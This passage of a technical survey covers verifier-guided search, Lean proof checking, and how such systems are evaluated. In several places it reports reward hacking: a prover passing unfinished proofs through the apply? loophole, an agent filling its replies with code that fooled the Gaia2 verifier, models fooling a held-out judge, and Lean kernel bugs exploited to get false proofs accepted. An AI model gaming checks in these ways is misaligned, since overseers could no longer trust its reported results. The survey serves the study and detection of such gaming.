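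Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compared the methods with up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N again over-optimised as N grew. The pessimistic method resisted this but stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough to justify a bolder choice. Their analysis favours pessimism when many answers score near the maximum and bolder selection when high scores are rare. Their method uses the top scores for each prompt to estimate how rare high scores are, then adjusts its selection rule. It reached higher peaks than the pessimistic method without Best-of-N's later decline, although its estimates can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

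### A different measure of success

Adam Block, a co-author of the pessimism paper, also co-wrote two 2026 papers that challenge its advice. One of them, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), measures performance by win rate instead of average reward. Win rate is the chance that the chosen answer beats a random answer from the base model. The paper also measures the reward model's error by how often it ranks two random base-model answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do far worse.

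The conclusion changes because win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one equally, as one loss each. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-N rely on rare answers with large errors, which barely affect the win rate. Win rate is suitable for comparing chatbots, but a poor guide where one terrible answer does more harm than many mediocre ones.

Too large an N still lowers the win rate. To address this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score. In the three-answer example, choosing from the top tenth gives a good answer 90 percent of the time, so the average true quality is 7.2 at any large N. The user still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method when a decline at large N is not a concern.

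### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that pessimistic rejection sampling is too conservative in practice. Its acceptance rule looks only at the score, so it has to hold back from all high scores, including deserved ones. Their alternative, called caution, lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the base model to a set of training prompts, with no need for human labels.
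2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal activity at one layer.
3. Train a small second network to predict that activity.
4. For each of the N candidate answers, measure the second network's squared prediction error. Return the answer with the highest value of score − λ × error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text. The name reverses "curiosity", a technique that rewards a learning agent for prediction errors so that it explores. In the three-answer example, penalizing only the polished wrong answers by more than one point would bring true quality close to 8 as N grew. If good answers looked just as unusual, the penalty wouldn't help.

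Yu, Wu and Block tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST reward model, using up to 512 samples. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard were outside its training data. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
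| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. On the other two tasks, returning the most familiar-looking answer worked best and adding the reward model's score made the results worse, so the gain there came from preferring typical answers.

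Some of that gain may come from formatting. For one GSM8K problem, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a detailed solution that halved the wrong person's load of laundry and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. It also didn't use the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and Yu, Wu and Block think the missing format is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Their main results compare caution with ordinary best-of-N, so they don't show whether it works better than the pessimistic method.

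Predicting the reward model's own features was essential to caution. When the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for caution in the same test. A larger second network predicted the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, perhaps because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

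### Directed search against fixed and corrected verifiers

A directed search uses each score to decide what to try next, whereas best-of-N does not. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the two on tiny programs built from six integer operations: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each task had a hidden program four operations long. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

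The sound verifier ran each candidate program. The learned verifier was a linear formula fitted to labelled random programs. Its only inputs were the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurred.

A single randomly sampled program had an average true reward of 0.079 over 60 tasks. Picking the best of 2,048 programs with the sound verifier raised this average to 0.831. With the learned verifier, true reward peaked at around 512 programs and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, even though the verifier's scores kept rising.

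The directed search started from one program and made 16 random edits at each step. It moved to the highest-scoring edit unless that would lower the score, and it ran for 250 steps on each of 40 tasks. Reddy M and Karmakar tried it against three verifiers:

| Verifier | True reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Sound | 0.869 |
| Learned, fixed | 0.178 |
| Learned, repeatedly corrected | 0.297 |

With the fixed verifier, the search got stuck within about 15 steps on programs that the verifier overrated. In another version, the experimenters ran up to 25 recently visited programs after every 25 steps, added the true results to the training data and refitted the verifier. The refitting repeatedly removed the reward for exploiting old mistakes, and true reward was still rising at the end.

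The corrected search remained far below the sound verifier because a formula that only counts operations cannot represent what a program does. It also used 250 true evaluations per task, so a fairer baseline would run the true evaluation on 250 random programs and keep the best. Directed search did no more damage than random sampling here, scoring 0.178 against 0.104, though the two experiments used different numbers of tasks. With only about 50,000 possible programs, the experiment illustrates a mechanism but gives little evidence about the size of the effect in a language model.

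A larger replication, with about ten billion possible programs and 100 tasks, gave a mixed result. The same kind of directed search reached 0.207 with the corrected verifier and 0.211 with the uncorrected one, so the correction failed the test that Reddy M and Karmakar had set in advance. They traced this to a flaw in the search, which compared new programs with a score from before the verifier's last correction. When they updated that score, the corrected version reached 0.282. With random sampling, the true reward of the programs the weak verifier picked levelled off instead of collapsing, and results with a stronger learned verifier were still improving at N = 4,096.

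They also used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. With a fixed reward model, the reward from real tests rose to 0.617, then fell to 0.063. When they regularly refitted the reward model on real test results for 10 percent of the programs, the final reward was 0.397, compared with 0.460 when every program's reward came from real tests. Each figure comes from a single training run.

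## Proof search checked by Lean

A learned reward model can give a bad answer a high score, and a larger search is more likely to find that answer. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, avoids most of this risk because its checker tests every step against the rules of logic. When a search with Lean goes wrong, the cause is usually an error in the statement to be proved or in the software around the checker.

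### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" is a function that takes a proof of the first and returns a proof of the second. If h is the proof of "p and q", then h.1 proves p and h.2 proves q, so the function returns the pair (h.2, h.1). A small part of Lean called the kernel works out the type of the finished program, or proof term, and accepts the term only if that type matches the statement.

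People seldom write proof terms directly. They write tactics, short commands that each build part of the term and leave a list of goals still to prove. Tactics are complicated programs and contain bugs, but the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. This suits AI well, because a language model's guesses can be unreliable as long as the kernel checks the final term.

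An accepted proof shows that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. A sound kernel never accepts a faulty proof, so wrongly accepted answers don't limit accuracy as they do with unit tests. If a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts will include one about 95 percent of the time, and Lean will identify it.

### Best-first search over proof steps

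A search can also use Lean before the proof is complete. Each state is a list of the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. At each step, the search takes the best-scoring state from a queue, the language model proposes several tactics with probabilities, and Lean runs them. The search discards tactics that cause an error and adds the new states produced by the others to the queue. It stops when a state has no goals left and Lean's kernel accepts the proof term.

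Here is a made-up run on the example above, where h proves "p and q" and the goal is "q and p".

| State taken | Tactic proposed | Probability | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: q and p | `exact h` | 0.5 | error, because h proves "p and q" |
| | `constructor` | 0.3 | two goals, q and p |
| | `cases h` | 0.2 | splits h into two facts, same goal |
| Goals: q, p | `exact h.2` | 0.6 | one goal left, p |
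| | `exact h.1` | 0.4 | error, because h.1 proves p |
| Goal: p | `exact h.1` | 0.9 | no goals left |

After the search expands the second state, the queue holds the state from `cases h`, with probability 0.2, and the state with one goal left, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A search that ranks states by total probability would expand the `cases h` state next, although the other state is one step from a proof. Dividing each log-probability by the number of steps reverses the order, giving scores of −1.61 for the `cases h` state and −0.86 for the state with one goal left.

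The difference is much larger for long proofs. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, and at each step the model gives the right tactic a probability of 0.8 and a single wrong one 0.2. Suppose also that after a wrong tactic, every state branches into five equally probable states, without end. A search by total probability then extends 422 useless states before finishing, while a search by average log-probability extends only the 30 states on the right path.

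With length normalisation, best-first search no longer guarantees finding the most probable accepted output, because the average can rise along a path, as it did in the example. This hardly matters to someone who needs any valid proof. A more serious problem is that the search may follow an endless run of likely but useless steps until the budget runs out. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the average never falls. Ranking by total probability would let the search move to other states, since the total drops below 0.1 after 45 such steps. One compromise is to divide the log-probability by the square root of the length, so that the score still falls, but more slowly.

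*BFS-Prover* (2025) used length normalisation to reach deeper proofs. It trained its model over several rounds, leaving out problems that beam search could already solve so that training focused on harder ones. It also drew training data from Lean's error messages. In the example, `exact h` fails and `constructor` works in the same state, so the model can learn from the pair to prefer `constructor`. The system proved 72.95 percent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in Lean, which was the best result at the time.

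### Tree search, whole proofs and agents

Most earlier provers relied on learned value estimates or on Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising branches and less explored ones. A value estimate can help predict whether the remaining goals are provable, whereas Lean checks only whether a tactic is legal. For example, in a proof of "p or q" from p, the tactic `right` is legal but leaves the goal q, which may have no proof. Lean is therefore an exact verifier for complete proofs but not an exact prefix verifier.

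BFS-Prover's result suggests that a prover doesn't need a separate value estimate if its model ranks tactics well. It doesn't show that best-first search is better in general, because BFS-Prover was also trained differently from competing systems.

The model can also write the whole proof and submit it to Lean, which is rejection sampling with a nearly perfect verifier. This needs no queue and runs easily in parallel, but a single wrong tactic near the end can waste an otherwise good proof. Newer systems reduce the waste by repairing failed proofs. *OpenProver* (2026) first writes a proof in ordinary language, then translates it into Lean and uses the error messages to fix it. If the errors reveal a gap in the argument, it goes back to the ordinary-language version. Its agents can also search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and check intermediate results separately. The loop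 continues until Lean accepts a proof or the compute budget runs out.

Such systems can now go beyond competition problems. According to a timeline published by Lean's developers, AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems during the 2025 Putnam, a difficult university competition. In 2026, Anthropic used AI to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned five years for that project, and the AI took 11 days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, followed in November.

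### A failed search proves nothing

Soundness means that the checker accepts only valid proofs. Completeness would mean that the search finds a proof whenever one exists, which no practical search guarantees. *RePro* (2026) reports a failure by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes whole proofs. The model had to show that (x + 5)(x − 4) − x(x − 1) = 2x − 20 for every real number x. It tried a general arithmetic tactic and then repeated another, `omega`, for over 100 lines. `omega` works on whole numbers, so repeating it could not have helped. The `ring` tactic, made for such identities, proves the statement in one step.

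With unlimited time, a program could check every proof term in order of length and eventually find a valid one if it exists. If none exists, the program would run forever. Searching for a proof of the statement's negation at the same time can sometimes settle the question, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement says what the author meant. Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily the two can differ. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the claim is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³), but Lean still compiles the statement.

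A mistake that makes a statement false is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove, for example by including assumptions that contradict each other, from which anything follows. A prover run on many statements will prove these accidentally easy ones most often. If 5 percent of statements are too easy and the prover succeeds on 90 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest, 32 percent of the theorems it proves will have statements that are too easy.

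Getting a language model's Lean translation of a problem to compile is easier than getting it to state the right problem. In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026), with up to eight candidate translations per problem, at least one passed Lean's type check for all but 18 of 1,179 problems. Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem would pass the same check. His post also roughly counts the mismatches in 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished, so the 13 percent measures incomplete coverage more than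 mistranslation.

Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for errors that leave a group out, since the theorem would then be false, but a list that mistakenly included too much could still have a valid proof.

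Experts can also disagree about whether a correctly stated theorem answers the original question, which no proof checker can settle. In the post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects to what OpenAI claimed for a Lean-checked theorem. The company described the result as a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. Woit points out that the official description of the problem excludes such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory.

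### Gaps, axioms and bugs

Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, so that they can work on other parts first. The file still compiles, with a warning, so an evaluation that counts every compiled file as a success will count unfinished proofs. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on statements derived from MATH-500. The model's apparent success rate was 15.1 percent, but it fell to 7.3 percent when proofs with gaps were excluded.

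An author can also declare a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, so a single line declaring the desired theorem as an axiom "proves" it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. The list doesn't include assumptions in the theorem's own statement, so a proof of "if P, then P" passes this check without proving P.

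The best-documented loophole in automated proving involves `apply?`, a tactic that helps people write proofs by searching the library for useful results. Leaving it in a finished proof has the same effect as `sorry`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains why Lean 4.9.0 sometimes gave no warning. The tactic marked the goal as done without recording an error. If the proof also contained an error about the sizes of types, processing stopped before the theorem reached the kernel. Lean then dropped the theorem without any message, so an evaluation script that checked only for errors and warnings found none.

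DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced several such proofs on PutnamBench, a set of Putnam problems written in Lean. *LeanTree* (2025) reports that two of the solutions DeepSeek published are incorrect for this reason. The small model had also beaten the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and *LeanTree* suggests that it may have learned the trick through reinforcement learning. This would be the same kind of reward hacking that occurs with learned reward models, although the kernel made no mistake. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, while *Seed-Prover* (2025) allows it but adds a check for false positives. A separate tool, SafeVerify, compares a submitted file with a reference file to check that it proves the same theorems. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, SafeVerify has been used on some entries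 on the PutnamBench leaderboard.

More faults were found in 2026, several with the help of AI. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw, again outside the kernel, in how Lean cut up strings of text. The flaw let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with blue check marks in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

Two bugs in July did affect the kernel. According to release notes from Lean (2026), exploiting the first required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. The recommended safeguard, a tool called comparator, still worked. It checks that a submission proves a given statement and runs the kernel on an exported copy of the proof. Comparator did not protect against the second bug. The kernel did not fully check certain complicated data types, so it could accept a proof of "false", from which every statement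 follows. Ramana Kumar had used AI to exploit this bug in a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Programmers have written other versions of the kernel in several languages, partly to catch such bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Checking a proof with several versions therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a deliberate attack. nanoda, a version written in Rust, did not have the July bug, but the notes from Lean (2026) report that Kumar's proof could exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. An attacker, or a search rewarded for every accepted proof,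 needs one flaw in each checker to get a false proof accepted by all of them.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, more than anyone could read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, identifies two short files that contain the whole claim. The remaining files are proof, which Lean's kernel can check without a human reader.

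The statement was unusually easy to trust because it was written before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding it to Mathlib, where experts in number theory vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The negative even numbers are written as −2(n + 1) for natural n, which is correct because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

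*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks in detail. The table pairs some of them with the faults they guard against.

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem differs from the Riemann hypothesis | Two tools compare it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | exact match |
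| Someone altered the library's definitions | Compare 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | identical, byte for byte |
| The proof contains gaps or added axioms | List the axioms behind the main theorems | only the three standard ones |
| Lean skipped a theorem before it reached the kernel | Run the kernel again on every file | all 175,187 accepted |
| The kernel has a bug | Run independent checkers on the exported proof | accepted |

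Compiling the code without errors would not have been enough, because Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the string flaw. The independent checkers avoided such problems by reading an export of the raw proof, which contains no code that could interfere with the checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. This addresses the worry that several kernels might each have a different bug.

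Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model had helped find the proof, so it mattered that others could repeat them. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. Repeating the check took much less time than finding the proof. con-leche checked all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

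Checkers can be incomplete too, and some at first failed to accept this valid proof. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped at its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older copy of con-leche declined the proof because that version didn't support one of the data types the proof used. Neither checker had found an error, but a script that recorded only "accepted" or "not accepted" would have counted both results as evidence against a correct proof.

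## How search with verifiers is evaluated

A proof that Lean has accepted needs little further evaluation if it proves the right statement. Most other searches return outputs that may still be wrong, and the usual measures of success capture different things, so a system can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

### Estimating the solve rate

The solve rate at k, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k outputs is correct. Drawing exactly k outputs per problem gives a noisy figure, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. The standard method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws a larger number of outputs, n, counts the correct ones, c, and computes this for each problem:

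pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-output subsets with no correct output. Suppose 2 of 10 outputs are correct and k is 5. Of the 252 subsets of five, 56 contain only wrong outputs, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. If fewer than k outputs are wrong, the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments, because every subset of k outputs is itself a fair draw of k. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, and gives only 0.672 here. For example, with two draws, a true success rate of 1/2 and k = 2, this estimate averages 0.625, while the true solve rate is 0.75.

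The solve rate has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its solve rate at 2 is 1/2, but putting its average success rate into the formula for a single problem gives 3/4.

A ranking of models can also depend on k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two imaginary models on three problems. The first solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

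| k | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |

The first model is far better if a user draws only one output, but the second is better if the user can draw a hundred and recognise a correct one.

The estimator assumes independent outputs, but the outputs of a single beam search share prefixes and often mistakes. When applied to one run, the estimator gives the chance that k outputs picked from that run include a correct one, which may differ from the chance for a fresh run. The safest fix is to repeat the whole search and count each run as one sample.

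### More samples or more problems

Extra samples do little to improve an estimate of average accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed released logs with 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. Two attempts at the same problem tended to succeed or fail together, with a correlation, ρ, of about 0.4 to 0.6, simply because some problems are harder than others. In that case n samples of a problem are worth only this many independent ones:

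effective samples = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between attempts at the same problem is 0.5, repeated attempts can reduce the variance of estimated average accuracy by at most a factor of 2. When average accuracy is about 50 percent, one attempt at each of 100 problems gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten thousand attempts at each reduce it only to 3.5 points, whereas one attempt at each of 400 problems reduces it to 2.5. Estimating solve rates at large k, however, does require many attempts per problem.

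### The accuracy of the returned output

A user usually receives one output, so the solve rate reflects what the user gets only if a perfect selector chooses that output. Bay and Yearick measured how much less accurate a majority vote over final answers is than a perfect selector. With 10,000 samples from Llama 3 8B, at least one answer was correct on practically every GSM8K problem they examined, but the majority answer was correct on 87 percent. With 256 samples from Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, at least one answer was correct on 88 percent of problems, but the majority answer was correct on 45 percent.

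Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. Ten samples have a 97 percent chance of including the correct answer. Drawing more samples pushes that chance towards 100 percent, but also makes it more likely that the wrong answer wins a vote among the samples.

A change that improves the solve rate can make the returned answer worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) found this with a method that sharpens the base model's distribution. The total probability of correct answers rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more.

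### Dividing failures among model, search and verifier

One way to find which part of a low-scoring system needs work is to replace the parts with ideal ones, one after another, and see how many more problems the system solves. The figures below are made-up results for a guided beam search on 100 problems.

| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| As built | 50 |
| Perfect choice among the finished outputs | 60 |
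| Same search, with perfect verdicts on prefixes as well | 78 |
| Exhaustive search with perfect verdicts | 85 |

The verifier accounts for 28 failures. In 10 of them it chose the wrong finished output, and in 18 it misdirected the search earlier. The search accounts for another 7, in which it missed correct outputs even with perfect verdicts. The base model accounts for the last 15. The split can depend on the order of the replacements, since a better verifier may make a wider search useful, and vice versa.

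The first replacement only requires checking outputs that already exist. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0 percent of tasks with one attempt. At least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0 percent of tasks, and a selector built from language-model judges chose a correct fix for 76.4 percent, which is 78 percent of the possible gain over one attempt. Of the 118 tasks that remained unsolved, 105 had no correct fix among the eight attempts and 13 were selection errors, so a better selector could have added at most 2.6 percentage points. Doubling the attempts to 16 would also have added little, since it raised the share of tasks with a correct fix only to 79.2 percent.

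Giving the judge used as the verifier access to the code repository raised accuracy from 67.0 to 69.6 percent on a set of fixes written by Qwen3.6-27B. Everything else, including the candidate fixes, stayed the same, so the gain came from better selection.

Perfect verdicts on prefixes are harder to obtain. An evaluator can complete each prefix many times and check the final answers, as Yu and colleagues did to count how often guided search discarded every workable path. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) instead simulated verifiers of different quality by scoring outputs against the right answer and inverting the score in a set share of cases. With CodeLlama-13B writing database queries and short programs, tree search did worse than best-of-N when the verifier's accuracy was 80 percent or lower, and began to do better at about 90 percent.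 The threshold may be different for a real verifier, because its mistakes cluster on certain kinds of output instead of occurring at random.

Exhaustive search is feasible only for some tasks. In translation, it showed that the model's most probable output was often empty, so the fault was in the model rather than the search. For other tasks, evaluators usually draw many independent samples instead, but this can't prove that the model is incapable. If none of 256 samples is correct, the model's success rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

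### Matching budgets

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, but there are several ways to count it. Suppose every solution has ten lines of 100 tokens each. The table compares best-of-32 with a beam search of width 4 that considers eight candidates per prefix.

| Quantity | Best-of-32 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Finished solutions | 32 | 4 |
| Tokens generated | 32,000 | 32,000 |
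| Calls to the base model | 32 | 320 |
| Calls to the verifier | 32 | 320 |
| Rounds that must follow one another | 1 | 10 |

Comparing search methods at an equal number of finished solutions favours beam search, as it did in the mathematics experiments. If the methods are instead compared at an equal number of generated tokens, the comparison omits the compute used by the verifier, which may be larger than the base model.

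*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice can reverse a result. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to MATH problems, and a fine-tuned copy checked each solution 32 times, writing out its reasoning before every verdict. Picking the solution with the best average verdict beat a majority vote without a verifier when both methods used the same number of solutions, and matched the vote with only a quarter as many.

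The checks used far more computation than the solutions. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each have this cost, measured in solutions:

cost = S × (1 + λ × V)

Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2, so eight checked solutions take 8 × 65 = 520 units of compute. If the four-to-one ratio holds at this size, a majority vote over 32 solutions matches their accuracy.

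| Budget for each method | Majority vote | Verifier | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 solutions | 8 solutions, cost 8 | 8 solutions, cost 520 | Verifier |
| Cost of 520 | 520 solutions | 8 solutions | Majority vote |

Majority voting levelled off at around 128 solutions, so the verifier did better at large budgets. Across the numbers of checks tested, the verifier needed about 8 times the computation to match majority voting, and 128 times to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8 percent.

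Measuring elapsed time can also reverse a ranking. As *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes, best-of-N can generate all its outputs at once, while beam search has to wait for the verifier after every step. If generating 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds and a batch of verifier calls takes one second, the best-of-32 search above takes 21 seconds and the beam search takes 30. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting over shorter answers. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster because the model generated the answers in parallel.

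Elapsed time depends on the hardware and the program. In *Beyond the Frontier* (2026), best-of-32 was among the slowest methods and beam search was faster, because the program generated the 32 samples one after another. An elapsed time means little unless the paper also states how many outputs the program generated in parallel.

### Testing the distribution

None of these measures shows whether a sampler follows the target distribution, because a sampler that returned the same correct proof every time would have perfect accuracy. On a small problem, an evaluator can check this by listing every accepted output, calculating its target probability and comparing that with how often the sampler returns it. For short outputs, best-first search can also give sound bounds on the overall chance of acceptance.

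The comparison needs enough samples, because even a perfect sampler's observed frequencies will not match the target exactly. In the earlier five-bit example, where the target gives 17 strings equal probability, those frequencies would be at a total variation distance of about 0.16 from the target after 100 draws and 0.016 after 10,000. Masking has a true distance of 0.44, so 100 draws would be enough to detect it, but not to detect a milder distortion.

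The choice of distance also matters. Suppose the target distribution is uniform over a set of outputs, and a sampler is uniform over only half of them. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats when averaged over the sampler's outputs, which may look tolerable, but infinite when averaged over the target's outputs, because the sampler gives half of them zero probability.

On large problems almost every output appears only once, so evaluators compare histograms of a simpler property, such as length. The distortion must affect that property for the comparison to detect it. In the earlier three-letter example, a faulty value estimate slightly raised the share of a's. All outputs had the same length, so a histogram of lengths would miss the error, but a histogram of the number of a's would show a clear shift in outputs of 1,000 letters. A difference beyond sampling noise proves that the sampler is distorted,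 but even when the histograms match, other properties may be wrong.

The reference histogram usually comes from rejection sampling, which is exact but can be slow.

### Held-out tests and human graders

A search should be evaluated with a final check that it could not use while searching. Suppose a test suite passes 5 percent of wrong programs. If a search submits one wrong program that it chose without seeing these tests, the program passes by mistake about 5 percent of the time. If the search can try 50 wrong programs against the tests and submit any that passes, it submits a wrong program that passes 92 percent of the time. Developers can cause the same problem by trying many versions of a system and publishing the one with the best held-out score.

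Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore kept SWE-bench's hidden tests away from their selector and used them only to score the results. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's review, faulty tests added 8.37 points to a model's reward during training, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20.

Held-out tests with the same flaws as the search's verifier still miss the same errors, as the weak and extended code tests showed. In another study from the review, researchers trained models against reasoning judges and used a separate "gold" judge for the final evaluation. The models' outputs fooled that judge too and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

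Human graders can look for faults that nobody wrote a test for, such as invalid reasoning behind a correct answer in mathematics. They should grade a random sample of the outputs the search returned, without knowing which method produced each one.

### Testing a verifier under search pressure

Developers usually validate a verifier on ordinary outputs, but a search returns unusual ones. The reward model in the earlier three-answer example was nearly always right about ordinary answers, but most of the answers it selected at large N were wrong.

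Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) checked the verifier for *Gaia2*, a benchmark for agents that use phone apps, against 450 hand-labelled runs. It agreed with the labels 98 percent of the time. When they used an initial version to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to fill its replies on search tasks with complicated code that contained no answer, and the language model inside the verifier accepted these replies. They stopped this by adding a check on the style of replies. They had also tested the verifier on deliberately altered runs, but they note that such tests catch only the behaviour that developers anticipated.

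A better test is to run the search at several budgets, collect the outputs it selects and compare the verifier's scores for them with trusted verdicts. If the scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, the search is exploiting the verifier's errors. For training, Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end. The two rates need to be reported separately because false positives matter more, relative to false negatives, as the number of candidates grows (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025).

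Finding no exploitation is harder to interpret, because a checker can have a loophole that the model never exploits. In an experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers planted loopholes in a checker for arithmetic problems and trained models against it. When the word "python" was enough to pass, final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a checker without loopholes. When a loophole worked only half the time, the model never exploited it.

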